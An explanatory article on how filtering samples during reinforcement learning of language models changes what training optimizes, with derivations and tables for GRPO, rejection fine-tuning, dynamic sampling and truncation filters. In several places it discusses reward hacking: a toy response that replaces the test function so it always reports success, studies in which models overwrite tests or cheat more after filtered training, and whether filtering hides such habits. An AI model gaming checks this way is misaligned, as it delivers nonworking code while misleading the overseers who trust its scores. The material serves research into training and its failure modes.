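# Does filtering training samples change what a reinforcement-learned model optimizes?

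## How a model is trained on a selected part of its own outputs

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behavior more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict text. The model writes responses to a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior) to make the high-scoring responses more likely. Nobody has to write the answers in advance, so the method suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one.

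Most training code discards some of the model's outputs before training on the rest. It may remove wrong answers, answers that ran past a length limit, answers that look like cheating, or all but the best of a batch. In *CARM* (2026), a filter on single responses removed about 55% of them on average while a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, trained. The model still finished nearly 20 points higher on AIME, an American mathematics competition, than it did without the filter. Some filtering is routine cleanup, which is how developers mostly treat it, but some changes what training pushes the model toward, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

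### One training step

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. They treat it as a probability distribution over responses, because it can write many different responses to the same prompt, each with some probability. A typical training step runs as follows.

1. The training code draws a batch of prompts, such as mathematics problems or programming tasks.
2. The policy writes several responses to each prompt. The responses to one prompt form a group.
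3. A checker gives each response a number, the stated reward. For mathematics and code this is often a program that compares the final answer with a known one or runs tests. For open-ended writing it is usually a reward model, a second network that predicts human judgments.
4. A filter, which is a rule about prompts, groups, responses or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), determines what will contribute to the update.
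5. The code subtracts a reference score, the baseline, from each reward. The difference is the response's advantage.
6. The code updates the parameters, and the changed policy starts again at the first step.

The Chinese company DeepSeek reports in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that each training step used 32 questions with 16 responses each, and that one of its models was trained for 10,400 steps. In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht (2025) treat the popular algorithms as variants of this loop that differ in how much weight each response gets in the update.

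### The policy gradient and the baseline

The simplest choice of weight is the reward itself. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, R(x, y) for the stated reward, and J for the average reward that the policy earns. Then

∇J = E[ R(x, y) · ∇ log π(y | x) ]

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the parameters and E is the average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself writes. The term ∇ log π(y | x) is the direction in which to nudge the parameters so that response y becomes more probable. Each response therefore pulls the policy toward itself, with a force proportional to its reward. The formula follows from one line of calculus. Average reward on a prompt is the sum of π(y | x) · R(x, y) over all possible responses, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, so the gradient of the sum turns back into an average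 that sampling can estimate.

The formula gives noisy updates when it uses raw scores. If every response to a prompt scores between 90 and 100, each sampled response strongly pushes the policy to produce it again, so the update depends more on which responses happened to be sampled than on which were better. Subtracting a baseline from each score reduces this noise. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as a change from asking how good an outcome was to asking how good it was compared with what one expected.

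The subtraction costs nothing on average, provided that the update uses every sample. For a baseline b, the extra term is

b · Σ π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) = b · Σ ∇π(y | x) = b · ∇(1) = 0

because the probabilities of all possible responses add up to one whatever the parameters are, and a constant has no gradient. Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give this proof along with its condition, which is that b must not depend on the response it applies to. The average reward of the group breaks the condition slightly, since each response's own reward is part of the average. One remedy, which the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, is to give each response the average of the others as its baseline. Han and Hu show that the two versions differ only by a constant factor, 7/8 for a group of eight, so the plain group average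 gives a slightly shorter step in the same direction.

The proof that subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged relies on summing over all responses, whose probabilities always add up to 1. If only some responses pass a filter, their probabilities add up to the acceptance rate P, which training can raise or lower. Subtracting a baseline can then change the expected gradient.

### Three procedures on one group of eight

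For example, a prompt might ask for a Python function that returns the median of a list. The policy writes eight responses. Responses 1 and 2 are correct. Response 3 replaces the checker's test function with one that always reports success, and it contains no working median function. Responses 4 to 7 are wrong. Response 8 hit the length limit while the policy was still reasoning, so it contains no code. The checker gives the first three responses a reward of 1 and the other five a reward of 0.

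Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the algorithm used to train DeepSeek-R1, calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Here the mean is 3/8 and the standard deviation is about 0.48, so each passing response gets an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The update uses all eight responses, making the first three more probable and the other five less probable. If all eight had passed or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group's rewards would provide no training signal.

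Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to imitate responses 1, 2 and 3. This raises the probability of those three, but nothing directly lowers the probability of the other five. The method is crude but works well. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, compared it with GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model that averaged 23.6% on three mathematics benchmarks before training. Rejection fine-tuning raised the average to 52.3%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%. Laboratories also combine the two methods. DeepSeek, for example, followed a first stage of GRPO with a round of rejection sampling and fine-tuning.

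Best-of-n keeps only the response with the highest reward. In the toy group three responses tie at 1, so the code has to pick one of them at random; with graded scores from a reward model, ties are rare. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) gives a typical recipe, in which each round draws 2,048 prompts, generates 32 responses to each, and fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring response to each prompt. Meta trained the early versions of its chat models in *Llama 2* (2023) this way before adding PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm that usually learns a second network, the critic, to supply the baseline. Meta also called the best-of-n stage "rejection sampling", so the name alone doesn't show how many responses are kept. Rejection fine-tuning keeps a correct response regardless of the rest of the group, while under best-of-n whether it is kept depends on the other seven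 responses, and one response is kept even when all eight are bad.

### Where filters sit, and the ordinary reasons for them

A filter saves the most time when it runs before generation, because writing the responses is often the slowest part of a training step. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier measurements in which generation took roughly 70% to over 90% of the time per step, and they measured 49% and 58% on two workloads of their own. If a prompt's past rewards suggest that the responses in its next group will all score the same, the code can skip the prompt before generating them. GRESO, one such method in their survey, generates up to 3.35 times fewer responses and reaches about the same final quality.

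Other filters drop whole groups after scoring. If the policy solves a prompt 90% of the time, a group of eight outputs will have identical rewards about 43% of the time. *DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which discards such groups and draws new prompts until the batch is full. To keep training stable, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) filter more aggressively in *RAGEN-2*. They rank prompts by how much the rewards vary within the group and keep only the top of the ranking. The loss usually includes terms that hold the policy near an earlier version of itself and keep its outputs varied. *RAGEN-2* argues that these terms push about equally hard on every prompt, so they make up nearly all of the update where the rewards barely differ, and the model's reasoning drifts toward templates that don't depend on the prompt.

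Developers filter single responses for the widest range of reasons. Many drop responses that hit the length limit, because such a response might have been on its way to the right answer, which makes its zero a noisy score. A programming agent may also score zero because its test machine crashed, which is not evidence about the policy. *RSI-Prime* (2026), a project that collects records of AI agents training other models, resumes interrupted runs where they stopped. It then keeps only the runs that followed the rules and closed more than half the gap between the starting model and a reference model, so it selects for success as well as cleaning the record. Developers also filter for suspected cheating. When a detector flags a response, they can drop it from the update, which is screening, or lower its reward, which is a penalty.

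With these filters, the same rewards can produce different updates depending on whether advantages are computed before or after filtering. In *Not All Rollouts Are Worth Learning* (2026), the code computes advantages on the full group, then filters, and does not recompute them. In the toy group, dropping response 8 this way leaves the three passing responses at +1.29 each and the four remaining failures at −0.77 each. These add up to about +0.77, a net push toward the kind of response that survives the filter. If the mean and standard deviation are instead recomputed on the seven survivors, the advantages become +1.15 and −0.87, which cancel across the group.

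Finally, some filters act on individual tokens. *Marco DeepResearch* (2026), which trains a research agent, masks out the instructions and tool outputs during its supervised stage because the model did not write them. GRPO has a built-in token filter called clipping. If the policy has changed since it generated a response, GRPO corrects for the change by multiplying each token's contribution to the gradient by an importance weight. Once that weight passes a set limit, the contribution can drop to zero. DeepSeek warns that too tight a limit removes the gradient for a significant number of tokens and makes the model worse.

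### Stated reward, intended goal and effective objective

"Objective" can mean three things here. The stated reward is the score the training code assigns, which is 1 in the toy case if the tests report success. The intended goal is what the developers want, which in the toy case is a function that returns the median. The stated reward is an imperfect measure of this goal. The effective objective is the quantity that training updates increase on average when they use only the samples kept after filtering.

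Response 3 earned full marks but computes nothing. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high stated reward without achieving the intended goal. For example, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* includes a coding environment where a small open model, Qwen3-4B, hacks the reward by overwriting tests. All three procedures treat response 3 like the honest solutions. GRPO gives it the same +1.29, rejection fine-tuning trains the model to copy it, and best-of-n picks it one time in three.

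The gap between the stated reward and the effective objective is harder to spot, because no single response displays it. In the rejection fine-tuning example, the policy wrote eight responses and the code kept three. If the code adds up the gradients of the three kept responses and divides by eight, the result is the plain policy gradient, which on average maximizes the probability of passing the tests. Dividing by three instead does more than rescale the update, because the number kept varies from group to group. Davis and Recht proved that the average update then maximizes something close to the logarithm of the probability of passing, which gives much more weight to prompts that the policy rarely solves. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the standard argument for baselines does not directly apply to this update, because the divisor depends on all the samples.

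A change of this kind is easy to miss because the reward function, the loss code and the logged reward all look the same, while the average update improves a different objective. In *EasyPPO* (2026), dropping truncated responses from every update improved the reward among finished answers while the share of truncated answers approached 100%. Anyone who logged reward only after the filter would have seen a healthy run. Good test results do not prove that the objective is unchanged. Gholipour and colleagues distinguish a guarantee that the update still follows the original objective from a correct update for a modified objective, and both from an observation that quality held up. They find that most work on filtering offers only the observation.

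There are four views of what filtering does, and a person can hold more than one of them, since filters differ.

- Filtering changes only the speed of learning, because the discarded samples carried little or no signal and the average update points the same way without them.
- Filtering sets a new objective, because the surviving responses are no longer a fair sample of what the policy writes.
- Filtering guards against reward hacking, because a response that never reaches the update cannot make its own trick more probable.
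- Filtering hides reward hacking, because the habits behind it can survive in responses that pass: in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini cheated more after training only on honest solutions, which it had written under a prompt encouraging it to cheat and then studied with that prompt removed.

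## The view that filtering changes only the speed of learning

If a model improves after its training code starts discarding half of each batch, the obvious explanation is that the discarded half was useless and the model learns faster without it. This is provably true for some filters. One argument for this view is that algorithms that weight and discard responses in quite different ways all raise the same quantity, the probability of a correct answer. Another is that dynamic sampling, a popular filter on groups, discards only groups that would have added nothing to the gradient.

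### Different weights on the same gradient

Suppose the stated reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and write p for the probability that the policy answers a given prompt correctly. The plain policy gradient raises the average of p over prompts. Davis and Recht showed that several other algorithms raise the average of h(p), where h is an increasing function that depends on how the algorithm weights its samples. By the chain rule,

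∇h(p) = h′(p) · ∇p

so on any single prompt all of these algorithms push in the same direction, toward more probable correct answers. They differ only in how hard they push, and h′(p) gives the strength.

The proof covers any scheme in which a response's weight depends only on whether it is correct and how many of the other responses in its group are correct. Suppose s of the others are correct, and let the response's weight be b if it is right and a if it is wrong. The probabilities of a right and a wrong response sum to one, so raising one lowers the other by the same amount, and the response contributes (b − a) · ∇p on average. Averaging over s gives ∇p times a number that depends only on p and the group size. The function h has that number as its slope at p. A filter that drops wrong answers is one of these schemes, with a set to zero.

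Rejection fine-tuning is such a filter, and its h takes five steps to find.

1. The probability p is the sum of π(y | x) over the correct responses y.
2. The gradient of log p is ∇p / p.
3. The gradient ∇p is the sum of π(y | x) · ∇ log π(y | x) over the correct responses.
4. Dividing π(y | x) by p gives the probability of y among correct responses only.
5. Therefore ∇ log p = E[ ∇ log π(y | x) | y is correct ].

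The right-hand side is what the training code estimates when it averages the gradients of the correct responses and ignores the rest. *RL2ML* (2026) uses the same identity. Sampling until a fixed number of correct answers has arrived would give exactly this gradient, but most code draws a fixed number of responses, G, and skips the prompt if none is right. At least one is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^G, so the average update is

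(1 − (1 − p)^G) · ∇ log p = [ (1 − (1 − p)^G) / p ] · ∇p

Integrating the factor in square brackets gives Davis and Recht's finite-sample formula:

h(p) = log p + (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/G) + Σ (1 − p)^r / r, summed over all r > G

The middle term is a constant and has no gradient. The last term shrinks as the group grows, which leaves the logarithm. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also interprets the formula as an update that raises the sum pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@G/G, where pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Under this procedure, a larger group therefore changes the objective as well as making the estimate less noisy.

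In a very large group, GRPO's mean reward and standard deviation are p and √(p(1 − p)). Subtracting the mean doesn't change the average gradient, while dividing by the standard deviation gives ∇p / √(p(1 − p)), which is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p. Davis and Recht say they don't know why this should be a good function to optimize. The result holds only roughly in small groups. The table shows h′(p), the factor by which each method multiplies ∇p, with values for groups of eight calculated from the exact formulas.

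| Method | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient, h = p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, groups of 8 | 7.7 | 5.7 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Rejection fine-tuning, very large groups, h = log p | 100 | 10 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 2.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| GRPO, very large groups, h = 2 arcsin √p | 10.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.3 |

With groups of eight samples, rejection fine-tuning favors rarely solved prompts far less than a logarithmic objective would, and GRPO is fairly close to a constant multiple of the plain policy gradient.

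### The same optimum under every h

Davis and Recht argue that these multipliers need not affect the final result. With a single question in the training set, every increasing h is maximized at p = 1. With many questions, a flexible enough model can reach p = 1 on all of them, which maximizes the average of h(p) for any increasing h. They compare the choice of h to that between hinge loss and logistic loss, two standard penalties for a classifier's mistakes, which lead to the same dividing line when a line can separate the data perfectly. They see no reason to prefer any h to plain p. On this account, a filter that turns p into log p changes the course of training but not the final result.

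They also note that h may affect how optimization proceeds, and that its practical effect is hard to predict when there are many questions. In experiments the effect can be large. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* introduces MaxRL, a method whose objective lies between p and log p and moves toward log p as the group grows. In one test, a small transformer learned to solve generated mazes over 9,000 training steps. An ordinary policy gradient with 128 attempts per maze ended up performing worse than MaxRL with four attempts per maze.

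With more training, the ordinary policy gradient might have caught up in the first test. That is harder to argue for a second test, in which a 360-million-parameter model trained for up to 50 passes over GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GRPO and the ordinary policy gradient peaked after about 10 passes. MaxRL overtook them at about 30 and went on to a higher peak. Speed alone can't explain this, because the slower method got the better result. Overfitting also matters with a fixed training set, and the same-optimum argument doesn't cover it. However, *ANCORA* (2026), which describes a system that trains a model on problems it poses to itself, reports no large or consistent difference between logarithm-style and GRPO-style weights in early runs that weren't set up as a controlled comparison.

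The argument also requires the reward to be the only term in the loss. Many recipes add a KL penalty, which penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference model, usually the one it started as. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Mroueh (2025) derived the success probability at which GRPO settles under such a penalty. It is higher than the starting value, but its level depends on that value and on the strength of the penalty, β. With the penalty, the choice of h also affects the end point. Take a prompt that the reference model solves 20% of the time, with β = 1. Maximizing plain expected reward minus the penalty gives a success rate of 40%, while Mroueh's recurrence for GRPO settles at 68%. With β = 0.1, which Mroueh used in practice, both figures are above 99.9%, so the argument still nearly holds when the penalty is weak.

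A bigger worry is that training rarely gets near the optimum, and a theorem about the optimum is of limited use for runs that stop early. In Mroueh's experiment, one pass over GSM8K raised a 500-million-parameter model's accuracy from 21% to 37.5%, and its success rate on prompts it never solved at the start barely changed.

### Why dynamic sampling leaves the direction alone

Dynamic sampling replaces every group whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. The case for the view that filtering changes only the speed of learning is much stronger here, because the argument applies to every step rather than only to the end of training.

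Let g be a group's contribution to the gradient, meaning the average over its responses of advantage times ∇ log π. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and so g = 0. Let k be the keep rate, the overall probability that a freshly drawn group has mixed rewards. The average contribution of a group in the refilled batch is

E[ g | mixed ] = E[ g · 1(mixed) ] / k = E[ g ] / k

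where 1(mixed) equals 1 for a mixed group and 0 otherwise. The last step works because g is already zero for every group that the filter drops. The new average update is the old one divided by k, a single number that is the same for every prompt. Its direction, the relative weight of each prompt and the function h all stay as they were.

The filter changes which prompts appear in the batch. With groups of eight, a prompt with p = 0.5 survives 99% of the time and a prompt with p = 0.1 only 57% of the time, so the refilled batch contains relatively few hard prompts. But the unfiltered batch had the same shortage of useful groups from hard prompts, because the other 43% of groups at p = 0.1 contributed only zeros to the gradient.

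The factor 1/k can be sizable. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) reports keep rates over the first 200 training steps at three model sizes, with 256 prompts and eight responses to each. About 34% of the responses fell in mixed groups for a 600-million-parameter model, and 44% to 49% did for the larger models. Refilling would therefore make the average update two to three times as long. In practice, common optimizers such as AdamW cancel much of this increase, since they divide each step by a running estimate of the gradient's size. Refilling still makes the average less noisy, because every group in the batch now carries some signal. This benefit grows as training goes on and the policy gets every response right on more prompts.

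*DAPO* reports mixed evidence on whether filtering changes only the speed of learning. A run with dynamic sampling reached the same performance in fewer steps, and in less time even though it had to generate more responses. This is what the derivation predicts. But when the filter was added as the last ingredient of the recipe, the score on AIME 2024 also rose from 42 to 50, the largest gain from any single ingredient. Either the run without the filter still had room to improve, or the filter did more than speed up learning, and one pair of scores isn't enough to determine which.

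*Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) reports a result that seems closer to what the theory predicts. A 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 71.2% on four mathematics benchmarks with ordinary GRPO and 70.6% with zero-variance groups removed and the batch refilled. A cleaner test would separately measure how many generated responses pass the filter and how much the policy learns from each one that passes, as *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) recommends. Comparisons at an equal number of training steps mix the two.

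### Conditions on the result

The derivation assumes that a group with no advantage contributes nothing else to the update. That is false if the loss contains a KL penalty or an entropy bonus, a term that rewards varied output. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that the KL term dominated the update during training on 190 mathematics problems that a small model had solved either every time or never in 512 attempts. If a filter drops such groups, it removes the penalty from prompts that the policy always or never solves but keeps it on the rest, which changes the objective.

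The change may well be desirable, since Wang and colleagues filter partly to stop the KL and entropy terms from dominating the loss. In *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026), however, training on hard problems was still unstable, though less so, when the filter covered these terms. DAPO's loss has no KL or entropy term, so it meets this condition.

The code must also average the loss in a way that doesn't depend on what the filter removed. Averaging within each response and then over responses meets this requirement. DAPO instead weights every token equally and divides by a token count. If that count covers the whole batch, removing groups changes the divisor by an amount that depends on how long the removed responses were. In a large batch, this change scales the loss by another nearly constant factor.

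Finally, the replacement prompts must come from the same distribution as the originals. *ReNCE* (2026), a training method that contrasts right and wrong responses, permanently removes any prompt that the policy answers correctly more than 80% of the time. Later batches come from a harder pool, so the average update gives more weight to harder prompts.

### The claim that dynamic sampling favors penalties

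Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Learning from Hard Prompts* that dynamic sampling does distort learning. They prove that the filter multiplies the average advantage of a correct response by 1/(1 − p^(G−1)) and that of a wrong response by 1/(1 − (1 − p)^(G−1)).

A correct response is in a uniform group only if the other G − 1 responses are also correct, which happens with probability p^(G−1), and its advantage is then zero. Removing these zeros raises the average advantage of the remaining correct responses, and the same reasoning applies to wrong responses. For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, filtering multiplies the average advantage by about 1.00 for correct responses and 1.92 for wrong ones. Gan and colleagues conclude that on hard prompts the policy learns to avoid the wrong answers it has seen, and learns too little from the rare correct ones.

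The theorem is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. The two factors are averages per correct response and per wrong response, and the filter also changes the number of each. On a hard prompt, it discards groups in which every response is wrong, so wrong responses become a smaller share of the batch. For p = 0.1 and groups of eight, the full calculation is as follows:

| | All groups | Mixed groups only | Factor |
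|---|---|---|---|
| Correct responses, share | 10.0% | 17.6% | 1.76 |
| Correct responses, average advantage | +2.09 | +2.09 | 1.00 |
| Correct responses, share × advantage | +0.209 | +0.368 | 1.76 |
| Wrong responses, share | 90.0% | 82.4% | 0.92 |
| Wrong responses, average advantage | −0.233 | −0.446 | 1.92 |
| Wrong responses, share × advantage | −0.209 | −0.368 | 1.76 |

Both contributions grow by a factor of 1.76, which is 1 divided by this prompt's 57% chance of producing a mixed group. The cancellation doesn't depend on these numbers, because the share of correct responses changes by a factor of (1 − p^(G−1)) divided by the chance of a mixed group, and the numerator cancels against the theorem's factor. The same happens for wrong responses. The balance also follows without algebra, because GRPO's advantages add up to zero within every group. Rewards and penalties therefore balance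 in any batch of whole groups, whichever groups the filter removes.

The factor of 1.76 does not favor hard prompts over easy ones either, because it applies to groups that survive filtering, and groups from this prompt survive only 57% of the time. The two effects cancel, leaving the same factor of 1/k for every prompt.

As a remedy, Gan and colleagues double the advantage of correct responses whenever fewer than half of the group's responses are correct. They trained two models for 200 steps with groups of 16 and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks. The average score rose from 34.6% with DAPO to 39.6% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 41.5% to 46.9% for an 8-billion-parameter model. Multipliers of 1.5 and 2.5 also beat DAPO, but by less. The chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts improved too, so the models had not narrowed to one way of solving each problem.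 They report the best checkpoint of each run, which somewhat inflates the scores of every method, but a gap of about five points at both sizes is large.

These gains show that a different objective worked better. Under GRPO's weights, correct responses supply a fraction 1 − p of the total weight on ∇p, and wrong responses supply the rest. Doubling the correct part therefore multiplies a hard prompt's weight by about 2 − p, or 1.9 at p = 0.1, while prompts that the policy usually solves keep their old weight. In Davis and Recht's terms, Gan and colleagues replaced h with a function steeper at low p. To show that they had repaired damage from dynamic sampling, they would need to apply the same doubling with dynamic sampling switched off and find that it helped less. None of their baselines does this. Their results fit better with MaxRL's, where extra weight on rarely solved prompts also helped.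 They also count against the idea that the choice of h hardly matters in practice.

### Masks, capacity and signal

Practitioners often explain the speed view in terms of masking. Wang and colleagues define a general filtering operator that sorts samples into groups and computes a statistic for each group, such as the variance of its rewards. The operator multiplies the loss by 1 if the statistic reaches a threshold and by 0 otherwise. They write that filtering "only masks gradients; it does not change the rollout distribution", and that dividing by the number of surviving samples just rescales the result.

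Both remarks are true of a single step, since the policy has already generated its responses when the filter runs. But a mask preserves the average update only if the terms it removes average to zero. If the code subtracts the mean reward p from every reward and then masks the wrong answers, a correct response keeps its advantage of 1 − p, and the average update becomes (1 − p) · ∇p instead of ∇p. A prompt that the policy solves 90% of the time then counts for a tenth of what it did without the mask, even though the responses are the same. The next batch will also differ, because the changed policy generates it.

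The speed view therefore depends on two assumptions. One is that the model has unlimited capacity, so it can reach p = 1 on every prompt. If raising p on one prompt lowers it on another, h determines which trade-off training makes.

The view is also correct only if the filter removes just the samples without signal. This condition can hold approximately. *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) argues that dropping responses with nearly zero advantages leaves the expected update unchanged in the limit as the cutoff goes to zero, provided that the code still divides by the full group size. But small details can violate the condition. To reduce noise, MaxRL subtracts the average gradient of all the responses in a group, and this term is not zero when every answer is wrong. The code still drops all-wrong groups, so the effective objective becomes the one for a group with one response fewer.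 With 16 responses per prompt, the difference would hardly be noticeable.

Other filters also drop groups whose rewards vary. Wang and colleagues drop those whose rewards vary only a little. On the puzzle game Sokoban, their filter kept about three prompts in eight, and the success rate rose from 12.9% to 23.6%. The dropped groups probably contributed little to learning, since a run that used only the quarter of groups with the highest variance reached 21.1%, against 11.0% for the quarter with the lowest. On FrozenLake, a navigation game in which variance differed much less between prompts, a similar filter lowered the success rate by five points. ReNCE drops every group in which more than half of the answers are right. This removes groups with usable advantages, such as one with six right answers out of eight, so the filter shifts the objective toward hard prompts. Its developers found that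 it worked significantly better than dropping only uniform groups.

Even *DAPO* doesn't fully satisfy the assumption. Its reward includes a length penalty that starts at 16,384 tokens and grows to a full point at 20,480, but its filter depends only on how many answers are correct. Suppose all 16 responses to a prompt are correct and one of them is 18,432 tokens long. That response earns 0.5 and the others earn 1, so without the filter it would get an advantage of about −3.9, a strong push toward shorter answers. But the filter drops the group because every answer is correct, so the length penalty stops affecting a prompt once the policy reliably solves it.

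## The view that filtering sets a different objective

Dynamic sampling is nearly harmless because it removes groups whose advantages are all zero. Filters on single responses usually remove responses with nonzero advantages. A common one drops every response that exceeds the length limit. How often responses exceed the limit depends on the policy, so training can change it. There is a short proof that filters of this kind change the objective, and experiments by two research teams fit it well.

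### What the update follows once rejected responses are gone

Take a single prompt. Let P be the acceptance rate and m the conditional reward, which is the average reward among accepted responses. Suppose that a rejected response earns zero, as happens when the checker looks for a final answer in a truncated response and finds none. The average stated reward is then P · m. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, split the objective of their reasoning models in this way. By the product rule,

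∇(P · m) = P · ∇m + m · ∇P

so training on the stated reward pushes in two directions at once. It makes the accepted responses better, and it makes acceptance more common.

If the code drops the rejected responses and subtracts a baseline b from the rewards of the others, the average update per generated response has two parts.

1. The reward terms add up to ∇(P · m), exactly as before, because the rejected responses had zero reward and contributed nothing to this sum.
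2. The baseline terms add up to b times the sum of ∇π(y | x) over the accepted responses, which is b · ∇P. Without a filter this part would be zero.

Subtracting the second part from the first gives

∇(P · m) − b · ∇P = P · ∇m + (m − b) · ∇P

If the baseline is the mean of the kept responses, then b = m and the last term disappears. The update then follows the gradient of m alone and does not discourage rejection.

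*EasyPPO* proves the same result for PPO using the quotient rule, assuming the critic has learned the exact mean reward of completed responses. The result holds for GRPO without that assumption. The probability of an accepted response is P, the probability that a response is accepted, times its probability among accepted responses. Its ∇ log π therefore contains a ∇ log P term that is the same for every accepted response in the group. The advantages of the accepted responses sum to zero, so these terms cancel in every group, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

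This cancellation is not exact in some implementations. The original version of GRPO divides each response's loss by its length, which gives the identical terms unequal weights, so they don't fully cancel. *EasyPPO* notes that a critic with a separate baseline for every token also breaks the response-level identity. Even then, each token is still compared only with continuations that finished.

The proof matters only if the policy can influence which responses get rejected. Suppose a test machine crashes on 5% of runs whatever program it receives. Then P is 0.95 for every policy and ∇P is zero, so dropping the crashed runs is better than scoring them zero, because it removes noise without changing the direction of the expected gradient. If programs that use a lot of memory crash the machine more often, P depends on what the policy writes, and dropping the crashed runs changes the objective.

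### Four treatments of a rejected response

The code can drop a rejected response before computing the baseline, drop it after computing the baseline over the whole group, keep it with a reward of zero, or keep it with a penalty of L. Each treatment gives an update of P · ∇m plus some multiple of ∇P, and that multiple measures how strongly the treatment pushes up the acceptance rate. The values below use m = 0.5 and L = 1, and omit GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

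| Treatment of rejected responses | Multiple of ∇P | P = 0.4 | P = 0.6 | P = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop before computing the baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drop after computing it over all responses | m(1 − P) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.025 |
| Keep with zero reward | m | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keep with penalty L | m + L | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The second row comes from setting b to the mean over all responses, P · m. This baseline is lower than the average reward of the accepted responses, so their advantage is positive on average, which makes the accepted set as a whole more probable. *EasyPPO* derives the same extra term for a critic trained on every response. In the last two rows, the update includes every response, so the baseline cancels and the multiple comes directly from the objective, which is P · m in one case and P · m − L(1 − P) in the other.

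Dropping samples after computing the baseline keeps only a fraction 1 − P of the push that the stated reward would give. When 40% of responses are truncated, 40% of the push remains, and when 5% are truncated, 5% remains. This treatment therefore opposes rejection weakly when rejection is rare and more strongly as it becomes common.

On a prompt that the policy never solves, m is zero, and so are the first three multiples. Only the penalty trains the policy to finish its responses to such a prompt. Even keeping truncated responses at zero reward does not, because a finished but wrong answer also earns zero.

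"Zero" in the third row has to mean the same score as a wrong answer. *DAPO* gives +1 to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one. If its code gave truncated responses 0, they would score higher than wrong answers, and training would lower the acceptance rate on any prompt where m was negative. By default, the code gives truncated responses a punitive score. If that score is −1, the treatment is equivalent to the third row with every number doubled.

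*EasyPPO* also bounds the size of the distortion. For a fixed baseline, the filtered and unfiltered updates differ by at most an amount proportional to the rejection rate, so a filter that removes 1% of responses can hardly change that update. But if the code drops the responses before computing the baseline, nothing in the objective keeps the rejection rate at 1%.

### How a worse policy can score higher

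Suppose policy A finishes 60% of its attempts at a prompt and gets half of those right, so P = 0.6 and m = 0.5. Policy B finishes 40% and gets 70% of those right. In 100 attempts each, they would produce these results:

| | Correct | Wrong | Truncated | Stated reward, P · m | Conditional reward, m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| Policy B | 28 | 12 | 60 | 0.28 | 0.7 |

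A is slightly better on the stated reward and much worse on the conditional reward. B gives two fewer correct answers than A and truncates 18 responses that A completes with wrong answers, so users get fewer answers overall from B.

Removing any response with a below-average reward from the accepted set raises m, the average reward of accepted responses. If a small amount ε of probability moves from accepted responses with reward r to rejected ones, m changes by about ε(m − r)/P, where P is the probability of acceptance. A wrong answer has a reward of zero, so this shift raises m and leaves the stated reward unchanged. With a graded reward, the shift can raise m while lowering the stated reward. For example, this happens if m is 0.5 and the rejected response would have earned 0.4.

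Dropping after the baseline also allows this exchange. On one prompt, its average update is a positive multiple of the gradient of log(P · m) − P. This expression equals −1.80 for policy A and −1.67 for policy B, so B still scores higher, even though the treatment always pushes P upward to some extent. A scores higher than B only under the two treatments that keep the rejected responses.

With a multiple of zero, the acceptance rate changes only as a side effect of improving m, so truncation can rise or fall. Consider a toy policy with three options (finish correctly, finish wrongly, run over the limit) and a separate parameter for each. An update along ∇m raises the first parameter and lowers the second by the same amount. The truncated share then grows while wrong answers outnumber correct ones, and shrinks once correct answers are in the majority. A language model has no separate parameter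 for running over, and habits that make its finished answers more accurate, such as checking a result twice, also make its responses longer. Whether truncation rises or falls in practice therefore has to be measured.

### The Skywork test

He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, in stages with a growing limit on response length. The limit in the first stage was 8,000 tokens, and any response that reached it got a reward of zero. About 40% of responses did so at the start of that stage.

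In the ordinary run, overall accuracy on the training problems rose from the beginning, but for the first 100 steps it rose mainly because the model finished more of its responses. Accuracy among finished answers, m, dropped sharply over the same period and then began to recover slowly. The m · ∇P term therefore dominated the early updates. The drop in m may be partly due to hard problems, which tend to need longer responses. As the policy learns to finish those responses, the average includes more answers to hard problems.

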